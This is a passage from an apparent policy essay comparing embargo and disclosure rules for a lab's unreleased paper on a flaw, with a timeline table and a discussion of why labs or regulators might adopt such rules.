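The table adds each rule in turn to a six-month embargo on the invented paper. It assumes that the rival belongs to the Forum and that the lab follows the rule and doesn't renew the embargo.

| Rule added | 1 July | 1 October | 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only the lab knows anything | No change | Everyone can read the paper, if the lab releases it |
| Sorting by content | The rival knows the flaw | Everyone knows the flaw | Everyone can read the paper |
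| Automatic expiry | Only the lab knows anything | No change | Everyone can read the paper |
| Announcement first (L3) | Everyone knows that a paper exists and why the lab is holding it | No change | Everyone can read the paper |
| Private sharing | The rival and other Forum members know the flaw | No change | Everyone can read the paper |
| Outside reviewer | The reviewer has read the paper, and the rival knows the flaw | Everyone knows the flaw | Everyone can read the paper |
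| Yearly count | Only the lab knows anything | No change | Everyone can read the paper and knows how many others the lab held back |

Automatic expiry and the yearly count look weak here because they help with other papers, the ones a lab would otherwise never release. They would combine well with sorting, which gets the warning out in time but relies on the lab to label its papers honestly.

### Why would a lab agree?

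Navaie points out that a lab that adopts stricter rules alone puts itself at a disadvantage to its competitors, and suggests that conferences, funders or regulators could impose the rules on all labs. Conferences have little power over a paper that a lab doesn't want to submit, and frontier labs don't depend on research grants. Regulators have more influence and could, for example, require large labs to include the yearly count in the safety documents they already have to publish.

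A lab might still adopt some of these rules on its own to attract staff. Researchers who need publications for their next job would probably prefer a guaranteed release date to a manager's assurance that most papers come out eventually.
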